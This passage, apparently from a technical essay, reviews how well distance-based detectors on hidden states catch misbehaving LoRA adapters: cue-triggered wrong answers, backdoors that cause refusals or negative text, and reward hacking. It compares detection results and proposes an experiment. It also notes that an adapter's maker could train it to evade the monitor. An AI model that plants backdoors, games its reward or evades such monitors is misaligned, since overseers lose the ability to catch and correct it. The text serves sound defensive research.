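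Pairing also removes much of the variation between prompts. If embeddings have the same variance with the adapter on and off, and their correlation across prompts is ρ, the standard deviation of the difference is √(2(1 − ρ)) times that of a single embedding. At ρ = 0.95 this factor is 0.32, so the same shift is about three times as large in standard deviations. If ρ is below 0.5, the factor exceeds 1 and pairing increases the noise.

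The correlation may well be low, because two responses to the same prompt can differ by chance from the first sentence onwards. To reduce this noise, the defender can average several responses in each condition, or generate one response with the adapter on and then feed the same text to the model with the adapter off. With identical text, Δ contains only the adapter's effect on the model's internal computation. The second method is less noisy, but it leaves out the effect of the words the adapter led the model to choose, so it is worth using both.

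A paired control needs the original base model and roughly doubles the computation. It shows that the adapter caused a change but not whether the change is harmful.

### Models that give wrong answers to Bob

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) tested the distance on models they had fine-tuned to make mistakes on a cue. They built 12 sets of yes-or-no questions and trained the models to answer correctly if the prompt contained the name Alice, but to follow a faulty rule if it contained the name Bob. For example, when asked whether a city is in the Northern hemisphere, a model answered yes for Bob if the city was in the Eastern hemisphere. They trained the models with rank-8 LoRA adapters on all the attention and feed-forward matrices, so the results are directly relevant to adapters.

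Their detector applies the distance to the outputs of linear classifiers, called probes, rather than to the embedding itself. In each layer, they trained a probe to predict from the hidden state whether Alice would label a statement true. They collected one probe output per layer into a short vector and fitted a Gaussian to the vectors for Alice's easiest questions. Then they tested whether the Mahalanobis distance separated Bob's hardest questions from Alice's hardest. The average AUROC was between 0.90 and 0.95, depending on the kind of probe.

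The detector could have succeeded in these tests just by recognising an unfamiliar name, because every normal prompt contained "Alice" and every anomalous one contained "Bob". Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, therefore used 16 names for each role. They calibrated on four of the Alice-like names and tested on other names of both kinds. They also applied the Mahalanobis distance directly to the hidden states. On Mistral 7B, the additional names made detection worse or no better on every task except modular addition.

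The table compares the best average result from 2023 with the 2025 results, which are averages over layers. An asterisk marks models that Johnston and colleagues say had not learned to treat the two kinds of name differently.

| Task | Probe outputs, 2023 | Hidden states, Mistral 7B, 2025 | Hidden states, Llama 3.1 8B, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 1.00 | 0.891 | 0.925 |
| Subtraction | 0.999 | 0.899 | 0.907 |
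| Multiplication | 1.00 | 0.857 | 0.936 |
| Modular addition | 1.00 | 0.875* | 0.867 |
| Squaring | 1.00 | – | 0.930 |
| City populations | – | 0.867 | 0.504 |
| Hemispheres | 0.997 | 0.812 | 0.513* |
| Sentiment of reviews | 1.00 | 0.597 | 0.532 |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 0.994 | 0.549 | 0.525* |
| Science questions | 0.83 | 0.464 | 0.419* |
| Capital cities | 0.88 | – | – |
| Authors of books | 0.79 | – | – |

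The overall AUROC in 2025 was 0.816 for Mistral and 0.741 for Llama. These figures don't equal the column averages, so they probably combine the layers in some other way. If scores followed bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.95 would mean 50% recall at a 1% false positive rate, while 0.816 would mean about 15% recall and 0.741 about 8%.

Several things changed between the two studies, so the new names can't explain the whole drop. The 2023 detector compressed each hidden state to a single number that tracked truth, which left about 30 dimensions instead of thousands. The shift calculation suggests that this alone should make a detector far more sensitive. Johnston and colleagues do not say whether they trained LoRA adapters or all of the model's weights. That may not matter much, because Mallen and colleagues tried both and found that probes worked only slightly better with LoRA than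 with full fine-tuning.

The distance probably did not detect the errors. Bob's faulty rule often gives the right answer by luck, and on those questions the model's answer is correct for both names. The AUROC on Mistral was 0.828 where the answers for the two names agreed and 0.790 where they disagreed. On Llama it was 0.750 and 0.712. The detector therefore did no better when Bob's answer was wrong. Mistral's results on modular addition also suggest this, since the AUROC was 0.875 although the model had hardly learned to answer differently for Bob. In both cases the distance seems to have responded to the cue.

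The results where the roles agree can be read more favourably. The model may follow the faulty rule internally even when the rule happens to be right, and a detector of abnormal computation should flag that. But this doesn't explain the results for modular addition or the reviews, where the models clearly behaved differently for Bob and the distance barely reflected it.

Changing the distance measure made little difference. Across tasks and layers, the Mahalanobis distance had a correlation of 0.97 with a nearest-neighbour method and 0.99 with a count of sparse-autoencoder features never active in the trusted data. The separation between the two groups of hidden states mattered more. Johnston and colleagues found that no detector did well when the squared distance between the groups' means was less than 1% of the total variance.

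A better estimate of the direction improved detection, as the shift calculation predicts. One detector was given the unlabelled test prompts in advance. It rescaled them by the covariance of the trusted data, found the direction in which they varied most, and gave that direction extra weight. This raised the AUROC from 0.816 to 0.936 on Mistral and from 0.741 to 0.791 on Llama. A defender can use the same method on a batch of recent responses, but it would help less when only one response in 10,000 is bad, because so few would hardly affect the variance.

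### Backdoors at different depths

Min and colleagues offer better evidence on adapters that somebody has deliberately corrupted. They trained rank-8 LoRA backdoors into four models, using seven kinds of attack and two aims, refusing harmless requests and writing negative responses. Their detector, called LCF, works as follows:

1. At the last token of the prompt, subtract each layer's hidden state from the next layer's, which gives the change that each layer makes.
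2. Standardise every coordinate of these changes by its mean and standard deviation on the 200 clean prompts, and compute the length of the result. This gives one score per layer.
3. Standardise the layer scores and combine them with a Mahalanobis distance, using Ledoit-Wolf shrinkage for the covariance matrix.
4. Flag the prompt if the distance exceeds a threshold meant to flag 10% of clean prompts.

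The covariance matrix in step 3 covers only 28 to 48 layer scores, so 200 prompts are enough to estimate it fairly well. The table shows how well single layers separated triggered from clean prompts on average, and how many triggered prompts the detector missed when it used only the third-last layer or all layers. It includes the two models that misbehaved without a trigger.

| Model | AUROC, early layers | AUROC, middle layers | AUROC, late layers | Missed, third-last layer | Missed, all layers |
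|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.675 | 0.807 | 0.821 | 9.7% | 9.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.605 | 0.794 | 0.892 | 14.2% | 0.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.518 | 0.827 | 0.955 | 0.1% | 0.7% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.580 | 0.722 | 0.872 | 8.2% | 6.8% |

The best layer for detection depended on the model, so a late layer that works for one model family may not work for another. In Gemma, the best layer was in the last third of the network for 11 of the 14 backdoors, and watching one late layer worked slightly better than watching all layers. In Llama, the best layer was in the middle third for seven backdoors, the last third for four and the first third for three. For one backdoor in Qwen2.5 7B, the third-last layer alone missed 70% of the triggered prompts, while the full detector caught them all.

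The full detector flagged between 12.5% and 15.7% of clean prompts on average, depending on the model, which would be far too many for most services. Min and colleagues attribute the excess over 10% to the small calibration set. Their leave-one-out procedure is another likely cause. It sets the threshold by leaving out each calibration prompt in turn, but it repeats only the shrinkage step, so each prompt still contributes to the means and standard deviations used to compute its own layer scores.

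Two results suggest that the detector responded to the backdoor and not just to the odd wording of the trigger. First, strangely worded jailbreaks produced their largest deviations in the first few layers of models without adapters, but Gemma's early layers hardly separated triggered prompts from clean ones. Second, in the two models that misbehaved without a trigger, even the best layer had an AUROC of only about 0.67. Their triggered prompts still contained the trigger and their clean prompts did not, so the signal should have remained if the wording alone had caused it.

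This is fairly good evidence that an impending change of behaviour moves the hidden states. It doesn't show that the output embedding moves enough. LCF measures each layer's change separately, whereas the final hidden state is, apart from a last rescaling, the sum of all the changes:

h_final = h₀ + δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δ_L.

Each δ is a vector, the change made by one layer. Suppose a trigger shifts one layer's change by 5 in a direction where the normal standard deviation is 1. If later layers pass the shift on unaltered and the final hidden state has a standard deviation of 20 in that direction, the shift is only 0.25 standard deviations there, down from 5. Later layers may instead amplify the shift, which would fit the results for Gemma. Obidov and colleagues' low recall for the last adapted layer doesn't show how visible the shift is in the final hidden state, because that recall is also for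 a single layer's change.

LCF also stops before the response begins. Once the model starts writing negative or unhelpful text, every later hidden state reflects that text, so the output embedding might carry a stronger signal than the prompt. But a backdoor that changes a single line of code would leave most of the response unchanged. Someone who makes an adapter and knows how a monitor works may also train the adapter to evade it.

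### Reward hacking in a space trained for reward

A study of reward hacking, a different kind of misbehaviour, scores whole responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a reward model to predict which responses people prefer, then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Reward hacking occurs when the language model learns to exploit the reward model's mistakes, for instance by writing repetitive or overcautious answers that score well but that people dislike.

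Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, trained a reward model called InfoRM to compress each response into a vector that keeps only what predicts human preference. They fitted a Gaussian to the vectors of responses written before reinforcement learning, then measured how far the vectors of responses written afterwards were from it. They used GPT-4 to label which of the later responses showed reward hacking.

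The hacked responses lay much farther from the mean than the normal ones, on four language models and 15 sets of prompts. The comparison avoids both calibration problems. The earlier and later responses were to prompts from the same datasets, so unfamiliar prompts can't explain the difference. The retrained model's normal responses stayed close to the original cluster, so the distance did not simply reflect that training had changed the model.

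However, the result depended on both the vector space and the distance metric. When Miao and colleagues used an ordinary reward model's vectors, outliers were more scattered and did not reliably correspond to hacked responses. On Llama 2 7B, Mahalanobis distance clearly separated the hacked responses, but Euclidean and cosine distance did not.

An output embedding isn't trained to discard irrelevant information. It also encodes the subject, language and style of a response, and variation in these can hide a shift related to harm. InfoRM's advantage comes from labelled preferences, so it may not help with harms that the labellers didn't notice or consider, much as Feng and colleagues' detector missed nearly all insecure code.

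Miao and colleagues also use the distance to track training as a whole. They convert each squared distance to a p-value with the chi-square distribution and report the share of responses with p-values below 0.01. This share stayed low early in training and rose sharply when hacked responses began to appear. To make the chi-square distribution fit, they first discard the most extreme original responses, which shrinks the estimated covariance, so the threshold probably flags more than 1% of ordinary responses. The rise is still informative because the same bias applies throughout training.

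The hacked responses were also well suited to detection by an average over the whole text, because GPT-4 looked for excessive caution, irrelevance, wordiness and repetition, which tend to affect an entire response. A backdoor that inserts one false sentence into an otherwise good answer would be harder to find, even in this space.

### An experiment to settle the question

None of these four studies measured the embedding that the basic method uses, which is the average of the adapted model's own final-layer hidden states over a full-length response. A direct test would need pairs of adapters that differ only in whether they misbehave. Researchers could train 100 harmless adapters on ten ordinary tasks, then train a twin of each with the same data, rank and random seed plus some harmful examples. Of the twins, 25 should have a backdoor that removes refusals, 25 should have a backdoor that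 inserts advertising, 25 should write insecure code, and 25 should weaken refusals without a trigger.

The base model and all 200 adapters would answer the same 800 prompts, made up of equal numbers of safe and harmful requests, each with and without a trigger. That makes about 161,000 responses, which is manageable for a model of 8 billion parameters. Human reviewers or a judge model would then label whether each response misbehaved. The labels have to describe the response and not the prompt, because a trigger doesn't always work. Triggered prompts that get a normal answer are especially useful, because if they score as high as those that get a harmful answer, the distance is detecting the trigger rather than the misbehaviour.

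For each response, the researchers would save the final-layer and earlier-layer averages, the last token's hidden state, a second model's embedding of the text and the adapter's short vectors Ah. They would estimate the covariance from at least 50,000 separate base-model responses to safe prompts and set each threshold to flag 1% of responses from a separate group of harmless adapters. Setting the threshold on the base model alone would leave the false-alarm rate for harmless adapters unknown.

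The main result would be the detector's recall, the share of misbehaving responses it flags, compared with the share it flags of the harmless twins' responses to the same prompts. Responses from one adapter resemble each other, so the sample size that matters is the number of adapters. With 25 adapters of each kind, the standard error of the recall could be as large as 10 percentage points, which is still small enough to distinguish a detector that catches most misbehaviour from one that catches almost none. The researchers should also report δ for each adapter, separating the constant shift from the part that appears only when the adapter misbehaves. They should repeat the test on a second model family, since the best layer varies.

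If the distance computed from the final-layer average flagged most of the misbehaving responses and few of their harmless twins, it would be worth using as a general alarm. If it flagged misbehaving responses and their twins about equally often, it would be measuring novelty. If it missed misbehaviour that the short vectors revealed, defenders would do better to inspect the adapter.
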